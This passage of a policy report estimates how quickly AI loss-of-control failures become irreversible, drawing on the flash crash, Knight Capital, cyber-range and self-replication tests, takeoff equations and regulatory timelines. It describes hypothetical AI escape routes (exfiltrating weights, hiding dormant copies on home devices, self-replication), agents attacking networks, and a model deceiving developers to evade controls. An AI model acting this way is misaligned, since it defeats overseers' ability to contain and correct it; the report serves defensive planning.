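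Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable way to counter an AI system that has already spread worldwide. He mainly emphasizes prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis. His study is preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would often be better where people can identify the targets. Many of his doubts also assume a very clever AI, and a swarm of simple programs might well fail without website names. Recovery from worldwide spread may therefore still be possible, but the study suggests that a government acting alone should not count on much breakout time left once the self-exfiltration window has closed.

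### Four difficult cases

So far, this report has treated the point of no return as a deadline that responders either meet or miss, which is more accurate in some cases than in others.

It fits best when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Suppose researchers discover a week later that the model can help attackers break into hospital computers. The developer can delete its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot find the copies that strangers have saved, however much it spends. If the aim is to get every copy back, the point of no return came within hours of publication, and B is negative by almost a week.

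If the aim is to keep the hospitals safe, there may still be time, because they can repair the weak points before anyone attacks. The same release therefore has two points of no return, depending on what people want to restore. The release is irreversible, but it may not be a loss of control in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since whoever runs each copy can still control it.

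The picture fits less well when responders have contained a system but cannot tell whether it left dormant copies behind. In Gruetzemacher's example, the system splits its weights into pieces and stores them on home devices with a small program that follows the news. When people appear to be lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the system, which now knows why its last attempt failed. This is speculation, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the system would need access to a great many devices and might run very slowly on them.

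Responders in this position have met their deadline, but they can't safely lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher sees two ways to be nearly certain: keep at least some of the restrictions indefinitely, or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Both are possible in principle but extremely expensive, and he doubts that anyone would choose them unless the incident had come close to destroying humanity. People would more likely wait a while, see nothing and reconnect. If a dormant copy then became active, a new and probably shorter T would begin.

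Gradual dependence on AI has no obvious deadline. In what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", organisations hand more of their work to AI systems over years, their staff lose the skills to do it themselves, and supervision becomes a formality. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. Suppose a government office lets an AI system decide who receives disability benefits. In the first year, the office could go back to human caseworkers within weeks. After five years most of those caseworkers have left, and after ten nobody remembers how to assess a claim without the system, but there was no particular day when it became too late to go back.

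Gradual loss of control may still end suddenly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes an "accumulative" form in which weaknesses build up until a trigger causes loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls the condition before such a trigger a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction could be enough. But the trigger is a poor marker of when the clock ends, because going back may already have been impractical for years.

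In the last case, people know how to reverse the failure but refuse to do it. Shutting down power and production across a continent might stop an entrenched AI system, but Gruetzemacher expects this to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Leaders could reasonably hesitate, especially if they were unsure the alarm was real. He suggests that a measure becomes justified once the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the measure would do. If leaders counted only the damage so far, they would wait too long, because an AI system that is still spreading may have done very little harm yet. They need to compare the measure's damage with the damage they expect if they do nothing, which they can only guess at early in an incident.

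Under the definition used here, a failure is irreversible if no one is willing or able to do what reversing it would take, so a refusal like this counts. Unlike the publication of weights, though, a refusal can be reversed. Leaders who reject a shutdown in March may accept it in June after a series of blackouts. If the shutdown still works in June, March was not the point of no return, although it would have looked like it at the time. Gruetzemacher suggests making the drastic measures less harmful in advance, for instance by preparing food supplies that don't depend on digital logistics, so that leaders are more willing to use them.

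### A date or a rising cost

In three of these cases, the point of no return gets closer because recovery becomes more expensive than people will accept. Only the published weights have a point of no return that can be roughly dated, because the cost of getting every copy back exceeds any possible budget almost at once. The point of no return therefore usually comes when the rising cost of recovery passes a limit that depends on who is paying and how frightened they are.

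The benefits office can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose that returning to human caseworkers would cost $1 million when the AI system starts work, and that this doubles every year as people leave and forget. If the government would pay at most $16 million, the point of no return comes after four years. In general, if the cost starts at *c* and doubles every *d* years, and the most anyone will pay is *W*, then

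T = *d* × log₂(*W*/*c*).

An auditor raises the alarm after three years, so D is 3.

| Most the government would pay | T | B |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 3 years | 0 |
| $16 million | 4 years | 1 year |
| $32 million | 5 years | 2 years |

The auditor's warning is the same in all three rows, but whether it comes in time depends on the government's budget. B therefore depends on both the failure and the budget for responding to it. Anyone who quotes a breakout time should also state the response they assume and its cost.

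Doubling the budget delays the point of no return by the time the cost of reversal takes to double. For the benefits office, that is a useful extra year. If the cost of removing an escaped AI system doubled every day, doubling the budget would add only a day, and spending sixteen times as much would add four. Willingness to spend more is therefore a poor substitute for acting quickly when a failure spreads fast. Real costs would rise less smoothly, jumping when a system leaves its first data centre or the last trained caseworker retires. Near such a jump, the point of no return is much more like a fixed date, because a slightly larger budget would barely delay it.

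The more expensive responses usually take longer to arrange, because more people have to agree to them. Suppose that shutting down one data centre would work for the next 4 days and takes 2 days to arrange, while cutting off a country's networks would work for the next 10 days and takes 14. The network shutdown has the longer breakout time, but it would come 4 days too late. Responders need at least one measure that they can complete before its own deadline, and here only the data centre shutdown qualifies. If they spend 3 days hoping that the problem will turn out to be minor, they will be too late for that as well.

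The formula also shows why preparation can replace some of the willingness to pay. If the benefits office kept enough trained caseworkers to halve the cost of going back, it would gain the same extra year as from doubling the budget. But it would have to pay their salaries even in years when nothing went wrong.

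## How long the breakout time could be

No known AI failure has reached the point of no return, so nobody has timed one from onset to that point. Estimates of T therefore combine models, guesses and measurements of similar events, in a mix that depends on the kind of failure. Regulators could reconstruct failures of trading programs to the second, but estimates for an acceleration of AI research rely mostly on equations, and the people who write them choose many of the inputs.

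An estimate of T also sets an upper limit on B.

### Cascades among automated systems

Gruetzemacher uses the term "cascade event" for a failure that spreads through loosely connected AI systems faster than people can supervise it, even though none of the systems is pursuing a strategy. Gruetzemacher compares it to a flash crash in financial markets. The best-known flash crash has an unusually precise timeline.

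On 6 May 2010 American share indices were already down more than 4 percent from the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The regulators traced the plunge to one firm that was selling about $4 billion of E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge an investment.

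According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (2010), the firm's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Over the same minutes, all the investors selling to change their long-term holdings sold about 80,000, while those buying for the same reason bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the market began to recover.

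The fall was still reversible when the pause came, so its T was longer than 13 minutes. The pause worked because it didn't depend on anyone understanding the cause. No person chose when it came, and it lasted five seconds, far too short for anyone to work out what was happening. The regulators took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and 147 days to publish final ones, going by the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (the CFTC regulates American futures markets).

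It also left the cause in place, because the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. FOW notes that a second liquidity crisis began at around 2:45. A search for wrongdoing would have given no warning. Drum (2010), a journalist, quotes the finding that nobody had manipulated the market, and points out that regulators can at least try to police manipulation, whereas a large sale is ordinary business.

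The other historical case lasted longer because nothing stopped it automatically. Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, which regulates American securities markets. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, customer orders switched on the old function, which kept sending orders to the exchanges without registering that the customers' orders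 had already been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, so D was close to zero and nearly all of the 45 minutes was R. The account that collected the unwanted trades also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool fell behind under the volume and raised no automatic alerts. While the system was still trading, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which switched on the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system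 from the market.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. At the average rate for the whole episode, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. With an automatic cut-off at that point, Knight would have had a minor loss instead of one that nearly destroyed it.

The point of no return depends on what people want to recover. Knight regained control of its servers after 45 minutes, but it could not recover the money it had lost. It ran short of capital, and by July 2013 it had merged with another company. If the aim was for Knight to survive as an independent firm, the point of no return may have come well before the orders stopped.

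These durations were measured, but applying them to AI is a guess. Neither case involved anything like a modern AI agent, and Knight's was a fault in one firm's software that affected other people's prices, not a true cascade. Share trading also moves faster than most activities. A chain reaction among purchasing agents could spread only as fast as suppliers accept orders, so it might take hours. But an exchange can close for five seconds with little harm, unlike a hospital or a power grid. Gruetzemacher has a separate category for fast feedback among AI systems that are deeply embedded in infrastructure. Stopping those systems would do more harm, so the point of no return could come sooner even if they moved no faster than a trading program.

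### How quickly intruders move

The best measurements of speed for AI agents that break into computer systems come from attacks by human criminals. CrowdStrike reported that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from first access to a second machine. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike says the average speed rose 65 percent in a year, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

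For the first half of 2026 there are only single cases and partial counts. In its *Threat Hunting Report* of August 2026, CrowdStrike describes one group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, and another that compromised more than 300 software packages in one day. Of the attacks the company observed on flaws with published exploit code, 88 percent came within 48 hours of the code's publication. This figure helps indicate how long defenders have to prepare before attacks begin, but it provides no information about T.

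CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks and has an interest in making them sound fast. Its data come from intrusions it noticed, which could bias the average in either direction. All these figures measure the time to an early step in the attack, when the targeted company may still have weeks to expel the intruder.

### AI agents on test networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks without human help. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with flaws for an attacker to find and chain together. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully and an industrial control system that takes 7. The corporate one, called "The Last Ones", has four sub-networks and around 20 machines, according to the news site The Decoder. The agent starts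 inside the network without any passwords and has to steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate range. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a later round, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

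The study of the two ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that results kept improving as the agents received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that fails with little computing power may therefore succeed with more, so a test that tightly limits computing power will understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two newer models then considerably exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI said it could not tell whether the newer results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

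None of these numbers measures how fast a model works. A model that can do a ten-hour task might take ten minutes or two days to finish it. The range results show how far an agent gets and how much computing power it uses. They support the claim that agents could carry out a whole intrusion alone, but they don't show how quickly.

The test networks are also easy targets. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. Results on harder targets are mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52 percent for evasion, almost the same as the 51 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion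 affects breakout time because an agent that avoids notice lengthens D. If these scores are representative, agents' ability to break in is improving faster than their ability to hide.

For AI agents in a real company's network, the Hugging Face attack does give a duration: under 13 hours to spread across several clusters.

### Copying itself

An intruder becomes much harder to remove if it can set up copies of itself elsewhere. AISI tests the skills this requires using a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers to run them on, installing the copy, and keeping it running. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

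In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computers and struggled with installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

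RepliBench tests the stages separately and often uses simulated versions of outside services. A model that cannot do all of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do them all could replicate. Suppose an agent had an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages. It would pass all four only 13 percent of the time, but with ten tries its chance of doing so at least once would rise to 75 percent. Failed attempts leave traces, so retrying is less useful to the agent if someone is watching for them.

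A newer result comes only from a weak source, the website Live in the Future. It reports that in May 2026 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of the model Qwen on another machine in 81 percent of attempts, up from about 6 percent for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's on guarded servers, so the result doesn't show that Claude could steal its own weights. Two versions of Qwen copied their own weights in 33 and 19 percent of attempts.

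Simple arithmetic can estimate how long replication would take, but the inputs are guesses. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and a connection ten times as fast takes about 13 minutes. At either speed, a model this large can't escape in the 27 seconds that the fastest human intruder needed to reach a second machine. A developer could slow the escape further by limiting how much data can leave its network.

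After that, growth depends on how long the number of copies takes to double, which nobody has measured. Ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand, which would take 10 hours at one doubling an hour, 10 days at one a day, and 10 weeks at one a week. The hourly rate would require a large supply of poorly defended computers with the right chips. A system that had to earn or steal the money to rent computers would probably grow at closer to the weekly rate.

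Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window would close during the first few of these doublings, once the system had a dependable backup, so it would last between about an hour and a few weeks. The agents of July 2026 show that a system can also do damage without copying itself. They attacked from OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. Whether the failure could be reversed then depended on what the agents had left behind.

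### AI that speeds up AI research

A capability jump could take the longest of the three to unfold, and people disagree about it most. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and choose which experiments to run next. The worry is a feedback loop in which better models do more of this work, so each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

Such a loop does not necessarily accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress keeps getting faster. If each needs twice as much work, every improvement takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI keeps making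 researchers more productive. These numbers are invented, but the dispute over AI research is largely about which of these cases applies.

Compute also limits how fast research can go, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a faster programmer still has to wait for the experiment to finish. A company short of chips may therefore gain little from automating its staff. Adding chips can speed a company up even if the loop is weak.

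The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, has supplied a much-used figure of 18 months for a full-speed takeoff. The period starts with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan turns this scenario into an equation:

*dF*/*dt* = θ × 10^*F* × √(*xK*)

*F* is capability, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and *dF*/*dt* is how fast it rises. *K* is the company's total compute, and *x* is the share spent on capability research. The term 10^*F* is the feedback from capability to research speed. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast using the system at the end of the takeoff as it is using the system at the start. The square root means that quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months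 and sets the constant θ so that the takeoff lasts 18 months.

Solving the equation for each quarter of the scale gives roughly 11, 4, 2 and 1 months, so the first half takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

Putting other values into the equation shows how much each assumption contributes. Each row of this table starts from the same initial pace.

| Assumptions | Whole scale | Second half |
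|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research and compute grows (Gan's version) | 18 months | 3 months |
| AI speeds up research, compute stays fixed | 32 months | 8 months |
| Compute grows, AI gives no further speed-up | 30 months | 9 months |
| Neither | 81 months | 40 months |

Removing either source of speed makes the second half about three times as long. So even without the feedback, the later stages should still go faster than the earlier ones if companies keep adding chips at the assumed rate.

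Gan also repeats his main results for a 36-month takeoff. If the slower version changes only the initial pace, the second half takes about 4 months instead of 3. Doubling the length of the takeoff would then add a year and a half, almost all near the beginning. Governments could use that time to prepare, but one that waited for an unmistakable sign of danger would gain little.

These results depend on inputs that Gan describes as a scenario rather than estimates. The tenfold speed-up and its even spread along the scale are both assumptions. The scale has no natural unit, so "halfway" means only that research has become about three times as productive. In the equation, progress keeps accelerating as long as better AI makes research faster on balance, so the equation can show what an acceleration would look like but can't help decide whether one will happen.

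The scenario's level of danger is also an assumption. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project a 75 percent probability of catastrophe for an unrestrained takeoff, and he assigns three quarters of the accumulated hazard to the last 3 months. That gives about a 29 percent chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months and, if the world gets through those, about a 65 percent chance in the remaining 3. Someone who thinks 75 percent is far too high could still accept that the risk is concentrated at the end, since that is when the newest and least understood systems arrive closest together.

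Other projections are less detailed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, and notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. These dates are for reaching automation, whereas the 18 months begin only once AI can do the engineering, so the forecasts don't conflict. In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, jumps as large as the one in cyber skills that came with Claude Mythos would happen every week or even every day. In the mildest, full automation might only keep progress on its present trend.

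### Has the acceleration started?

IFP finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of the research. It separates software engineering from "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. The evidence is stronger for engineering, where Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time on a task that involves speeding up the training of AI models. On taste, IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar time, five to seven days. Two people working on one problem are a very small sample, and Anthropic ran the comparison on its own models.

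Measurements conflict on whether all this help makes AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. Independent benchmarks run by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch has no model of its own to promote, which is a reason to give its result more weight. But a benchmark built from released models would miss any acceleration still inside a company.

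Two findings from September 2026 are also evidence against a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, reported no sustained doubling of research speed. Anthropic seems to have a strong commercial reason to claim faster research, so its negative finding is more credible than a positive one would have been.

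Both findings describe the present, and the loop could strengthen as models improve. A clear signal might come late. In Gan's equation, the pace of progress doubles after about 7 months, with 11 months remaining. If a company waited another six months to confirm that the doubling was sustained, it would announce the result in month 13, with 5 months left. The absence of a sustained doubling is therefore good evidence that such a takeoff is not in its last stages, but much weaker evidence that it is not in its first few months.

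IFP mentions two things that might hold progress back even after full automation. Companies could run short of useful training data, and models might keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messy tasks where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is.

Another argument for a long T is that the economy adopts new technology slowly. A factory has to replace machinery, and a hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers. This is a good reason to expect gradual dependence on AI to take years, but a weaker reason to expect capability jumps to be slow, because the feedback loop needs only a few companies to adopt their own models. IFP suggests that automated research could widen the gap between the systems companies use internally and those they sell. Slow adoption outside these companies could also help hide a jump,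 since most people would still be using older systems.

The length of a takeoff does not by itself determine T, because faster research is not in itself a failure. Suppose the failure is that a company lets a model with a hidden aim help to build its successors. Onset is when the model first influences a successor, and the point of no return is when the company can no longer shut the successors down. If onset came at the start of Gan's scenario and the point of no return at the end, T would be 18 months. If the model with the hidden aim appeared only halfway along the scale, T would be 3 months at most. No model in this literature specifies where on the scale control would be lost, so that part of T is a guess for any takeoff.

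### Ranges for T

| Kind of failure | Plausible T | Measured | Modelled | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade among automated systems | seconds to hours | flash crash still reversible after 13 minutes; Knight lost over $460 million in 45 minutes | no timed model of AI agents in other industries | whether AI agents elsewhere would fail as fast as trading programs |
| Agents that intrude and spread | minutes to weeks | 29 minutes on average for criminals to reach a second machine; agents' success on undefended test networks and on separate replication tasks | time to send the weights, plus the number of doublings times the length of each | how fast copies could find computers; when removal becomes too expensive |
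| Capability jump from automated research | weeks to years | growing automation of research; no recent speed-up on Epoch's benchmarks as of August 2026 | 18 or 36 months for Gan's whole scale, about 3 or 4 for the second half | how strong the feedback is; where on the scale people would lose control |

The lower ends of these ranges are less certain than the upper ends. For intruding agents, "minutes" assumes that an early step such as stealing credentials already makes the failure irreversible, which would be true only if the victim were badly prepared. For capability jumps, "weeks" assumes something close to IFP's most worrying scenarios, and nobody has observed anything like them.

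One kind of failure can also lead to another. An automated research programme might produce a model that escapes, and a failure with a T of many months would then become one with a T of days. People who had planned for the slow failure would have to respond to the fast one.

### Why a short T can leave more time than a long one

Breakout time depends on when people notice a failure as well as how fast it unfolds, so a fast failure can leave a usable breakout time and a slow one can leave none. If a jump becomes irreversible after 3 months (13 weeks) and a monitoring team notices it after one week, B is 12 weeks. If a jump takes 18 months (78 weeks) to become irreversible but nobody outside the company understands what is happening until week 76, B is 2 weeks, although T is six times as long.

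Knight Capital had a chance to act even before onset. At 8:01 on the morning of the loss, an internal system began sending e-mails that named the old function, and it had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. This gave Knight 89 minutes of warning, about twice as long as the failure itself lasted. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. If they had, they could have prevented the failure, or at least decided in advance to disconnect the servers, which would have made R much shorter.

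Slow failures are easy to miss because they start with small changes. In Gan's version of the takeoff, the first 3 months cover only about 4 percent of the capability scale, which an outside observer could reasonably attribute to ordinary progress. The last 3 months cover about half of the scale. A regulator that examined the company every quarter would find little new at its first examination and could miss half of the takeoff between its last two. Four examinations spaced evenly along the scale would fall at about months 11, 15, 17 and 18.

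## How long institutions take to respond

A breakout time is long or short only relative to the response time R. In the invented cloud example, verification took 3 days, decision 5 days and execution 2 days, and everyone who had to agree worked for one of two companies. A government response involves more people at each step, and some of them may first have to create the legal power to act.

### Regulators that can already act

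The fastest public responses come from regulators using powers they already have. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to revise their instructions to pilots, and the aircraft kept flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, saying that satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to a link between the accidents.

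R was therefore one day in China and three days in the United States, mostly because the FAA waited for evidence that the crashes had a common cause, while the Chinese regulator considered two similar crashes in five months sufficient reason to act. Counted from the first crash, both regulators took more than four months to ground the aircraft.

A regulator takes longer to respond when it needs a new rule, even a narrow one. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic pauses for trading in individual shares on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash and more than three months before the final findings on its cause. It could decide early because an unnecessary pause does little harm.

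### Legislatures

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. Legislators spent nearly all of that time deciding on the law. The European Parliament and the member governments reached a political deal in December 2023, and the governments gave their final approval in May 2024. AI changed a good deal in the meantime. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

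Execution is taking even longer. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both sets of high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The first high-risk duties will therefore take effect six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them.

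The postponement went through the same institutions as the Act but took only about eight months. It covered much less, and the legislators had a deadline, which they had not had for the Act itself. Without the amendment, the high-risk duties would have begun to apply six days later.

California was quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. However, Wiener had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom had vetoed it that September. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months.

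Legislatures may act faster in an emergency than these figures suggest, since the legislators were preparing for future failures rather than responding to one already under way. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later.

But the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency on 30 January, so the response took 55 days, and 49 of those passed before there was a bill. Ministers used older public health powers in the meantime. By March, infections in Britain were doubling every few days, and Parliament could not make up for the earlier weeks by passing the bill quickly.

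### Reporting deadlines

Authorities outside an AI company can't respond to a failure until somebody tells them about it. Three sets of rules now give developers a deadline for reporting failures.

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
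| EU code of practice | serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | a death | 10 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers the risk |
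| California's SB 53 | any other critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | safety incident | 72 hours | learns of the incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one has happened |

The EU code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

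The New York entry gives the wording of the bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after negotiating changes to it, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from *determining* that an incident had occurred. If a developer had good reason to suspect an incident on Monday but needed a week to confirm it, the legislature's wording would require a report by that Thursday, and the governor's by Thursday of the following week.

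These deadlines all start at or after detection, so they don't shorten D at the company that reports. Anthropic did not discover its January breach until August, so no deadline could have started before then. The five-day limit would not have brought the Hugging Face attack to light sooner either, because OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the attack.

The Medicare case is different, because the Australian government learned of it at least ten days after OpenAI did. A 72-hour rule could have saved a week or more, but only if it had required OpenAI to tell Australia. Ordinary reports under these rules go to the EU's AI Office or to a state agency, which would still have had to pass the warning on to Australia.

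SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself across rented servers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the incident met another part of the definition. One such part covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Yet a report would be most useful when a model has just begun copying itself, while there are few copies to remove.

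For a failure that meets the definition and has a breakout time of one week, a 15-day reporting deadline is too long. A company could lawfully wait all 15 days, and the state would learn of the failure eight days after it became irreversible.

### Treaties

Governments have negotiated some treaties in months and others over many years.

| Agreement | What prompted it | Adopted or opened for signature | In force |
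|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | discovery of the ozone hole, published May 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
| Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | UN resolution calling for a treaty, December 1961 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Covid-19 emergency, declared 30 January 2020 | 20 May 2025 | needs an agreed annex and 60 ratifications |

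The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was quick partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting them in January 1985. Government experts turned these guidelines into a draft in less than four weeks during the summer of 1986. The convention also needed only three states to accept it, and it took effect 30 days after they had.

It also required very little. A state has to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across its borders, but the treaty doesn't restrict how it runs its reactors. Chernobyl also prompted governments to negotiate on reactor safety, but they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. The duty to report was therefore in force six months after the accident, and the general safety duties after ten and a half years.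 This is probably the best evidence that the speed of a treaty depends on what it requires of the states that join.

The Montreal Protocol was more demanding, since it required countries to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Governments agreed on it 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. They had already signed a general convention to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, which gave them a forum and a legal framework. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. The protocol also lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, so later decisions could be faster. But chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974, 13 years before the protocol was agreed.

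The slow treaties asked states to give up something valuable. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, most of the world's countries renounced nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, which revealed a gap in the treaty's inspections, but the International Atomic Energy Agency took until May 1997 to approve a model agreement for wider inspections. Each state still has to accept those inspections separately.

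The WHO agreement stalled because countries that provide samples of dangerous viruses want a guaranteed share of the vaccines companies make from them, and negotiators could not agree on the terms. They left the terms to the annex, and no country can sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex.

### Does it take a disaster?

Many people in AI expect governments to act only after something terrible has happened. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports a conversation between the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the unnamed head of an AI company. The executive did not expect governments to intervene before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". He saw this as the best case, because the alternative was a later and larger catastrophe that might be irreversible.

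Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes and then had to improvise.

Governments sometimes regulate without waiting for a disaster. No AI disaster preceded the EU AI Act or SB 53. The ozone hole had no identifiable victims when governments agreed to cut CFCs, and it may not have influenced their decision. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators did not take the hole into account because scientists had not yet established its cause. A disaster does not guarantee a fast response either. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the WHO pandemic agreement still took more than five years to adopt.

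These cases better support a weaker claim, that a disaster makes governments decide faster if somebody has already done the groundwork and the measure is cheap. A handful of treaties cannot prove even that, and the list excludes treaties that governments never concluded.

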